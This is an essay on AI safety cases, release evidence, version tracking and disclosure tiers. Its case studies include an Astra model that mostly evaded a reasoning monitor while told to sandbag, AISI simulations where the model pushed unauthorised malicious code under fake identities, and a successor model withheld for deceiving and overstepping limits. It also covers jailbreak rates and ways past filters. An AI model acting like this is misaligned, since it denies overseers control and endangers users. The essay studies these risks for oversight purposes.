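A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. The writer starts with one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing those until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check.

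For Tern, the overall claim might be that a public release with the filter won't lead to serious break-ins. Larkfield could try to support this by claiming that attackers can't get hacking help from Tern, but the third hole makes that false for experts. It therefore needs another claim, perhaps that its staff would notice and ban anyone who spent several days probing the filter, but Larkfield never tested whether they would. A safety case makes this gap obvious, when it could easily be overlooked among many good test results.

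OpenAI's Safeguards Reports have much of this structure. To show that malicious users won't cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff can argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards for each claim and ways to test them. One suggested test of monitoring is to hire attackers and see how many accounts they can create before anyone detects them.

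Writing the argument out also exposes assumptions about how safeguards combine. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and monitoring catches 95% of the rest, only one attack in 400 succeeds, provided the two fail independently. If the same disguise gets an attack past both, as many as one in 20 could succeed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters so that they would be less likely to fail together.

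A conventional safety case usually has to convince a regulator who can refuse permission, whereas OpenAI's writers have to convince their colleagues and bosses. In either case, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is, and they can only cover the dangers they have thought of. OpenAI's framework calls for an answer to every plausible *known* route to severe harm, which is probably as much as anyone can ask.

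### Muse Spark: from "high" to "moderate or lower"

Meta introduced its version of the readiness report on April 8, 2026, the day it announced Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company presented a revised safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control. It promised Safety & Preparedness Reports that would explain its test results, the reasons for each deployment decision, and the limitations it was still working on.

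Under Meta's framework, chemical and biological risk is "high" if a deployment could substantially contribute to any of several scenarios, including one in which a small group with low or moderate skills succeeds at complex laboratory work. According to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta couldn't rule this out for Muse Spark without safeguards. The model did substantially better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and it scored 92.0 on tasks about carrying out real attacks, the same as an openly available model that Meta tested for comparison. Meta therefore rated the risk "high", and its framework allowed a release only if safeguards brought the rating down to "moderate or lower".

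Meta describes several layers of safeguards. The system refuses dangerous requests, Meta tries to detect and deter people who keep trying, and it analyses users' behaviour over long periods. It withholds most of the details so as not to help attackers. To show the public how well the safeguards work, it offers a comparison of refusal rates:

| Dangerous requests refused | Meta AI with Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
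|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (BioTIER test) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Chemical agents | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |

The comparison somewhat favors Meta, which tested its own finished product but accessed its rivals' models through cloud services that leave out any extra protections in the rivals' own apps. This affects the ranking much more than the risk rating, which depends on whether 98% is good enough.

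Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful answers, and each request has a 2% chance of producing one. The attacker would have to make about 1,000 requests, and 980 refusals on one account ought to attract attention. On those assumptions, refusals and monitoring together could make a strong case for release. But if the attacker finds one phrasing that works every time, 20 requests are enough and monitoring has very little to detect.

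Meta's other tests suggest that this is a real concern. An automated attacker that could adapt over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those attacks covered disallowed content in general and targeted the bare model, so the rate for weapons questions in the finished product may be much lower. Outside testers also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them before launch.

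The refusal rates support the claim that Meta AI turns down straightforward requests for help with weapons. The claim that it also stops patient attackers depends largely on monitoring that outsiders can't examine. Meta has a good reason to keep the details of that monitoring secret, but it could show them to an independent body and publish that body's opinion, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest.

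The rating also applies only to Muse Spark inside Meta's own products, with no programming interface for outside developers. Meta says it will write further reports if it deploys the model in substantially different ways. It has put off a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-funded expert group develop a new biological weapon, because it says less advanced scenarios are more relevant to the current deployment. It believes the risk may be similar. The reason for the delay isn't entirely convincing, since experts can use the Meta AI app like anyone else.

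Meta identifies its decision-makers more precisely than OpenAI does. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the key people deciding whether the model had crossed a risk threshold, and the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams took part in the review. These two officials also oversee and conduct the risk management, so they were partly judging their own work. Meta had given early versions of the model to a small percentage of users before the final assessment, with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on.

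The published report is dated April 28, 20 days after the announcement. Meta's April 8 post refers to the report in the present tense, so an earlier version may have been available that day. The post was much more favorable than the report. It said Meta's results showed strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured, but didn't mention that Meta had rated the unprotected model "high" for chemical and biological risk, or that adaptive attackers did better against Muse Spark than against two competing models. Readers of the post alone would not have known that the release depended on the safeguards working.

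### GPT-6 Astra: releasing a "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework is strictest about Critical models. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On August 18, it promised a revised framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, in a post that still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI released the model two days later.

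It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt rule. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. But the framework's worked examples of safeguards cover only the High level, one step below Critical, and the September 1 post states what Astra's safeguards must achieve without giving a standard for measuring whether they do. OpenAI may have had a fuller standard internally.

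OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm, and its argument for release addresses both. A malicious person could use the model for an attack, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody had authorised. On malicious use, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test used the model without the filters that the public version has. Four outside firms, which could see more of how the safeguards work than an ordinary user can, found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks, and it added protections against them.

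OpenAI expects that some general-purpose jailbreaks for Astra exist and wants them to take considerable time and effort to find. This is a fairly clear statement of residual risk, though an estimate of how much time would make it more useful.

Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack under the standard protections, but 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders. The case for release therefore depends heavily on OpenAI approving the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it considered, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

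To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI relies mainly on Astra being well behaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As a backup, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it steps in.

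The same card contains evidence that this backup is getting weaker. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. This matters most for OpenAI's judgements that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in speeding up AI research, because OpenAI assumed in both that Astra did its best. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back on its own initiative, but a good readiness report would still state how much the two judgements depend on that assumption.

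OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the decline in monitoring in its launch-day summary, where many more people would see it than in the full card. On September 9 it also revised the card to state that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

That caveat soon looked important, because later in September AISI reported on simulations in which Astra had created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source software projects without authorisation. It did so in 29.2% of the simulations, none of which involved real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, whereas OpenAI's own tests had found it better at staying within its authorised limits. Astra often seemed to recognise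 that it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was unsure and sometimes attacked targets it had stated were real (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

Both sets of tests can be accurate, since they put the model in different situations. But the conflict shows why a readiness report should list the findings that would reopen the decision. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but it decides what counts as reasonable evidence. The day after AISI published its results, OpenAI added its always-on agents to Astra's card.

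### Systems that nobody releases

At about the same time, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model did badly on alignment tests. Jackson, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should be making it, given how much money depends on having the best model on the market.

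A decision to withhold a model needs a readiness report for the same reasons as a decision to release one. Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. A published decision should state whether the release is cancelled or delayed, what the model did wrong, and what would have to change before a release. It should also say what happens to the model in the meantime, because OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model. OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments", so its framework doesn't require it to publish anything about a model it withholds.

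The same gap affects models in internal use. OpenAI's framework does cover them, and requires even a model rated only High for hacking to have protections against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. But the resulting paperwork is internal, and outsiders normally learn about it only if the model later goes on sale. They have good reason to want it sooner, because OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face incident during an internal test.

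OpenAI's August 18 post shows that a company can report on internal use before any release. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every internal use in which models had tools. It described a new system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. The company also admitted that many projects involving Astra were still on hold because they didn't meet its new security requirements. This information is useful to outsiders and doesn't obviously help attackers. However, OpenAI chose when to publish and what to include, and it published only after an incident was already public.

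### Periodic reports or one for each release

OpenAI and Meta publish their main safety reports when they release something, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its models together.

A report tied to a release concerns one decision about one system, and it has to be finished by the launch date. That deadline also gives the writers a reason to conclude that the system is ready. When releases come quickly, the argument ends up spread across several documents. On September 22 OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's card and referred readers to the previous generation's card for their safeguards. A week later it added the always-on agents. A reader who wanted to know the overall risk from OpenAI's products in October had to piece it together.

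Periodic reports can cover internal models, withheld models and the combined effect of everything a company is running. Their writers are also less likely to be holding up a launch. The drawback is that a company can release a model between reports. Astra went from "cannot rule out" Critical ability to public release in 27 days. If OpenAI had published only quarterly reports, on dates unrelated to Astra, the chance of one appearing in that period would have been about 30%.

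A company could combine the two by reporting both on a fixed schedule and whenever it makes an important decision, such as giving staff access to a model above a threshold, releasing a system or holding one back. OpenAI made its August 7 announcement the day after it reached its conclusion about Astra, so a fast report is feasible, at least in short form. The extra work should be manageable, since OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards.

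Tern shows why the fixed schedule is also worth having. Larkfield wrote its readiness report in June and loosened the filter in August. This change came with no new model or launch, so nobody had to argue that Tern was still safe to offer. A quarterly report in September, a month before the break-in, would have forced Larkfield to make that argument or notice that it couldn't.

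## Matching the evidence to the system that is served

Larkfield's system card was accurate in June but became outdated in August, when the company loosened the filter. Such mismatches can arise before release, at release or months later, and outsiders can rarely see them.

### How a true report comes to describe the wrong system

Training produces a series of snapshots, and developers often start testing before the last one exists. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". The remaining training may have changed the model very little, but readers can't tell. Anthropic used the final snapshots for the tests in its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, except where it noted otherwise.

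A developer can also test the right weights in a configuration that customers can't get. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's launch post for Astra listed a score of 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test. Hours later, it listed 11.5%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, and that the company was looking into changing the figure back. Both scores may be correct, but only the lower one seems to describe a configuration that customers can buy. The tools around a model can affect its score even more. Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the test's standard set.

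Some models come in several forms. Grok 4.20, for example, can work as a single agent or as several agents together. The tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) cover the single agent unless otherwise stated, so people using the multi-agent version are relying mostly on evidence about the single-agent version.

After release, the same product name can refer to different versions of a model. Many developers offer an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could call "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months without changing their software, while the company moved the name through ten documented releases. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch, so two system cards can give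 different scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" and both be correct.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. It expects the effects on behaviour to be minor. That may be true for most customers, but a small change to a safety classifier could matter a great deal to someone relying on a test of that classifier.

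System prompts also affect a model's behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with its system prompt, than through the API (the interface that lets other software call a model) without one. A prompt can also change without the developer's approval. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

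Finally, different companies can host the same model weights on their servers. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the model's answers. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq doesn't. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Test results from one host may therefore not apply to another.

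### Chain of custody

In court, the "chain of custody" is the record of who held a piece of evidence between the crime scene and the trial. For an AI system, it is an unbroken, checkable link from the version tested to the version served.

Abraham and Bucknall test for it with three requirements, all of which must be met. The evaluation report must give the tested version a unique identifier, outsiders must still be able to use that version, and the report must describe the method in enough detail for them to repeat the test.

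Even a sound report can become uncheckable if outsiders lose access to the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's hosting service planned to keep it until September 10. For those 143 days, outsiders could repeat a test only through Amazon. After that, they could not repeat it. Losing access is also a problem for investigators who want to re-run a model after an incident.

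In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well companies disclose changes made after release. It covers nine developers with their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. One person scored the developers on 29 questions, about topics such as version names, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and the hosts on four separate questions. All the scores were based on public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the companies independently. Where every company got zero, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples.

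The average developer scored 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI came top with 23 and Meta bottom with 8. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how to pin an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
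| Lets an outsider match an API response to the evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the partial exception, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous abilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the reported score may not be that of the released version.

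The zero in the last row partly reflects a strict standard. A customer who calls "claude-opus-4-7" can easily find the card for Opus 4.7, but no developer offers a way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the response are the ones it tested. The response comes back with a model name, but the customer has to trust the developer that the name is accurate.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and published a detailed, forty-page system card for it, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the safety scores. The scores are for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offered a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor could guess that this snapshot was the one tested, because its date is the day GPT-5 launched, but couldn't confirm it. The auditor also couldn't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the tested system,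 because those policies cover the whole service and aren't tied to model versions.

The auditor might also worry about OpenAI's terms of use. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, though only Cohere prohibits it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which a company could stretch to cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. But OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic, and it isn't clear how often these clauses deter university researchers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in research, auditing or governance, which would at least remove the doubt.

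The scorecard measures what outsiders can see, so a company may keep excellent internal records and still score badly. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026 or earlier, before the cards for Fable 5 and Astra appeared.

### Catching changes from outside

A silent update changes a deployed system's behaviour without anyone publicly tying the change to a version and date. Outsiders can sometimes detect one without the developer's help, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do it.

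A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers report the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token back and record the probabilities. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because a server handles many requests together. So they compare each day's averages with the next day's, and flag a change only when the shift is far outside the normal variation. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

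They monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models with publicly available weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

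These changes are only suspected, because no provider confirmed them. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software, and it works only where the provider reports probabilities (23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models). It would also have missed Larkfield's change, because the letter "x" isn't a hacking request and would have passed both the old and new filters and got the same answer.

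### A release record for Tern

Larkfield could have made its own change easy to trace. Suppose it released Tern on June 29 with a record of the four components that make up the system, and loosened the filter on August 5, in the sixth week:

| Component | At release, June 29 | From August 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | version 1.0, hash 9c41… | same |
| System prompt | version 7, hash e2b8… | same |
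| Hacking filter | version 3, hash 51fd… | version 4, hash a07c… |
| Tool permissions | version 2, hash c63e… | same |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string.

The record shows that only the filter changed. To work out which of June's results survive, Larkfield also needs to know which components were running in each test:

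| Result reported in June | Components in the test | After August 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tern solves 26 of 40 hacking tasks | Weights, system prompt, tools | Still holds |
| How often Tern itself refuses hacking requests | Weights, system prompt | Still holds |
| Specialists found three ways past the filter, and Larkfield closed two | All four | Needs new tests |
| How often the filter blocks harmless questions | All four | Needs new tests |

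The specialists' result is the most worrying. Loosening the filter may have reopened the two closed holes. The third used to take an expert several days and might now take an afternoon. Larkfield can start by replaying the specialists' old attacks. OpenAI runs this kind of regression test on Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. But a replay finds only known holes, so Larkfield would have to bring the specialists back to look for new ones.

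Until they finish, the argument for releasing Tern to the public has lost its main support, but the argument for giving 20 vetted security firms access without the filter is unaffected. If Larkfield had changed the system prompt instead, all four results would be in doubt, because every test used that prompt.

Anthropic had to do something similar two days after releasing Fable 5, when it changed a safeguard so that an older Opus model would answer requests about developing advanced language models. It then rewrote the system card's description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about alignment that no longer applied, and marked some concerns about the model's welfare as relating to the earlier version. The dated entry lets readers see which statements the change affected, but it lists only edits to the text and doesn't mention any new tests.

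### What a hash can prove

If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. Anyone who downloads a model can therefore compare its hash with the one in the evaluation report to check that their copy is the model that was evaluated.

Customers of a closed service never receive the file. If Larkfield publishes the hash of its filter in June, it can't give an investigator a different file in October and claim it is the original. But the hash doesn't prove that Larkfield's servers were running that filter when a particular request arrived, because Larkfield could publish the correct hash for version 3 and serve version 4.

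The host Replicate comes closest to solving this among the companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and return to the same version later. This shows that permanent version records are practical in a commercial service. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

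Cryptographers are working on stronger evidence. A provider can use a method called zkLLM to prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. But Chauvin and colleagues note that each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. TOPLOC is faster, but both methods need the provider's cooperation. For now, anyone who wants to know what a closed service was running has to rely on the company's logs or get inside access.

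A hash also doesn't show whether a change matters. Correcting a comma in the system prompt changes the hash as much as deleting every safety instruction does, so someone still has to decide which changes need new tests.

### When a change should lead to new tests

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining the term for changes like Larkfield's. (The legal meaning of a "substantially modified" model is a separate subject.) Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers, each with its own consequence:

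| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance from the old ones | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

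Larkfield's new filter would set off the component trigger immediately. If the system now refused far fewer of the fixed safety questions, the capability trigger would apply as well, and Larkfield would have to repeat its evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify how large a shift must be to count.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the test set. If Larkfield knew the safety questions, it could make version 4 block them all while letting through similar requests worded differently. The score would stay the same and the capability trigger would never go off. Regulators could replace the questions regularly or let qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, but they expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

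The component trigger is much harder to game in this way, because it depends on whether something changed and not on a score. It relies on honest reporting, and it would generate many notices about trivial edits. It would still be the most useful of the three for an investigator, because trivial notices are easy to ignore and a missing one can't be recovered. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a serious jailbreak, a developer should fix its filter within hours and can log the fix afterwards. The public log could give only the component, version and date, so it needn't help attackers.

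Developers will probably object to the cost and to losing the freedom to adjust their products without announcing it. Makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under formal rules for disclosing and re-testing changes, so the idea is at least workable. It fits downloadable models less well, because the original developer doesn't control what other people do with the weights.

### When the standard itself changes

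Even if the weights, prompt and filter are all on record, readers still need to know what standard the developer applied. Safety frameworks change too. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how well developers announce those changes.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens after a bad result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

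On a strict count, the reader would not learn of 64% of the 392 material changes in these revisions from the developer's account. In about half of those cases, the developer had at least mentioned the general area of the change, so a lenient count lowers the figure to 30%. Zhu excluded four of the twelve revisions from these percentages, all of them xAI's, because xAI had published no account of them.

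Some of the silent changes are important. OpenAI dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not include this change among the twelve items in its change log. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced this benchmark with "historical rates", which is much harder to check, and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions.

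Three quarters of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Developers also added 173 new commitments. On the strict count, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, which suggests that developers mention the areas they weaken about as often as the areas they strengthen, but are less clear about what they changed there.

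The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The rate also depends on how finely the text is divided, and the strict figure fell to 49% when Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment. The individual examples are more reliable because Zhu published the old and new wording side by side.

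Announced changes can matter just as much, but readers can take them into account. Meta's earlier framework barred the company from releasing a model rated "high" and required it to reduce the risk to moderate. The 2026 revision replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta listed this in its change log. Readers of the case for releasing Muse Spark, which Meta rated "high" before safeguards, can therefore find out that the rule had changed. Meta was less open in 2025, when it replaced the text of version 1.1 without changing the version number, so two people citing that version could be referring to different rules. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

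Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with all edits marked, provides most of this information. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, and the one that Zhu checked showed all five material changes in that revision. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0, which contained 86 material changes.

Larkfield's release record should therefore have a fifth row for the safety framework, with its version, date and hash. If Larkfield raised its threshold from half of the tasks to two thirds in September without announcing it, Tern's score of 26 out of 40 would fall just below the new threshold. Somebody who looked up the framework after the October break-in would then conclude that Tern had never needed a filter.

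## Who reads release evidence and what each reader needs

A complete, dated release record would answer most of the questions about Tern's filter, but few people need all of it. Larkfield's head of safety has to decide whether to release the model. A hospital thinking of buying the model wants to know whether it's safe for patients to use, and the hacking results don't help much with that.

| Reader | Decision | Main question | Detail needed | What the reader can do if the answer is poor |
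|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who approves the release | Release, delay or add conditions | What could still go wrong, and who disagrees? | Residual risk, objections, results that would reverse the decision | Refuse, or order more tests |
| Regulator | Whether to step in | Did the developer keep its promises and obey the law? | Thresholds, framework version, who ran each test, dated changes | Ask for more, investigate or penalise, where the law allows |
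| Outside evaluator | Whether to back the developer's claim | Would I get the same result? | Snapshot, settings, prompts, transcripts | Decline to back the claim, and explain why |
| Deployer or buyer | Whether to use the system, and with what limits | Is it safe in my product? | Tests of the version on sale, known weaknesses, notice of changes | Buy elsewhere, restrict its use or add a filter |
| Researcher or journalist | What to believe and publish | What did the developer leave out? | Methods, full results, earlier versions of the report | Publish criticism |
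| Insurer or investor | Whether to cover or fund the company, and at what price | How much could this cost, and how often? | Amount of use, failure rates, past incidents | Charge more, exclude AI losses or walk away |

Only the approver can stop a release before it happens, so they need to see the bad news first. An engineer's objection on page 200 is little use to someone about to sign a one-page decision. The other readers mostly act later, and their power varies a lot. A large bank can refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers its questions, while a school buying ten licences has to accept the public card as it is.

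Deployers need results for the configuration they will use. A business building on Anthropic's API would overestimate Claude Opus 5's performance if it relied on the claude.ai results, because the model did worse without that site's system prompt.

Insurers need to know how often a system causes losses and how large those losses are, but release evidence rarely covers this. If attackers exploit Tern's unfixed vulnerability twice a year and cause $1 million of damage each time, the victims lose $2 million a year. An insurer that covers 50 possible victims also has to consider whether one attacker could hit them all in the same week, causing $50 million of damage. Both figures are far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm, so a developer could fully follow a framework like OpenAI's without producing the numbers an insurer wants.

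For their Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people about what they look for in test results. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to repeat a test. All the policy interviewees cared about who had reported a score and said that policymakers need clear takeaways because they have little time. The software therefore uses the same record to show researchers a list of the missing settings and policymakers a plain sentence explaining that the prompting is undocumented. The interviewees came from the team's own networks, and none is listed as a buyer, insurer or investor, so the needs of those groups are still partly guesswork.

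Different readers' needs conflict. An evaluator needs the exact attack to confirm a weakness, but publishing the attack would give it to everyone. The approver needs staff to record their doubts frankly, but staff may not write them down if they expect regulators, investors and opposing lawyers to read them. The same worry affects what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclose less about risks than about abilities, and notes that good ability scores help sell a model while reported risks could invite lawsuits.

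### A weakness in a biology filter

Tiered disclosure can handle the conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposes three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted experts in government, research and other AI companies also get full descriptions of the threat and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses go only to those who have to act on them, such as the developer, the deployer, the evaluator or a national security agency. More people can learn about a weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

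Suppose Larkfield launches a second model, Plover, on January 15, with a filter for dangerous biology requests. On March 2, an outside tester finds a disguise that gets requests past the filter in 30 of 50 attempts. Larkfield expects to need ten days to fix this. It could send these messages:

| Reader | Date | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | March 2 | "Plover's biology filter has a gap until about March 12, so please turn off biology questions for users you can't identify." |
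| Regulator | March 2 | "A disguise beat version 2 of our biology filter in 30 of 50 attempts, our logs show no misuse so far, and we will block all biology questions if we have no fix by March 12." |
| Evaluator | March 2 | "Here are all 50 attempts with transcripts and settings, and we would like you to attack the new filter before we switch it on." |
| Public | March 12 | "From January 15 to March 12, disguised requests could get past Plover's biology filter, and an outside tester succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts before we fixed it." |

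The public hears last because on March 2 the news could help an attacker a lot, and most people could not act on it. The deployers' message leaves out the disguise for a similar reason. If Larkfield has thousands of business customers, one may be an attacker, and a message to all of them will probably leak. The deadline also matters, because if Larkfield had promised to tell the public only "once we have fixed it", a weakness that proved too hard to fix could stay secret forever.

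### Arguments for and against tiers

The main argument for tiers is that attackers can read public reports. If developers had to share details with everyone or no one, they would often withhold them, even from evaluators and regulators. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted to set each reader's level of access by security clearance or legal mandate. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. On that view, a developer can remove the dangerous details from a public report and still keep most of its argument.

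More detail about safeguards also helps trusted readers find gaps, but it makes a leak more damaging. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of information about safeguards. At the lowest level, evaluators get a list of the safeguards and the kinds of incident the company tracks. At a higher level, they also learn how accurately the filters sort requests, and at the highest, they get the filters' exact thresholds and training data.

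The main argument against tiers is that the developer usually decides which results go in which tier, and can easily label an embarrassing result as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that only "aims" to tell governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer's framework lets it choose what to tell them and does not commit it to publishing evaluation reports.

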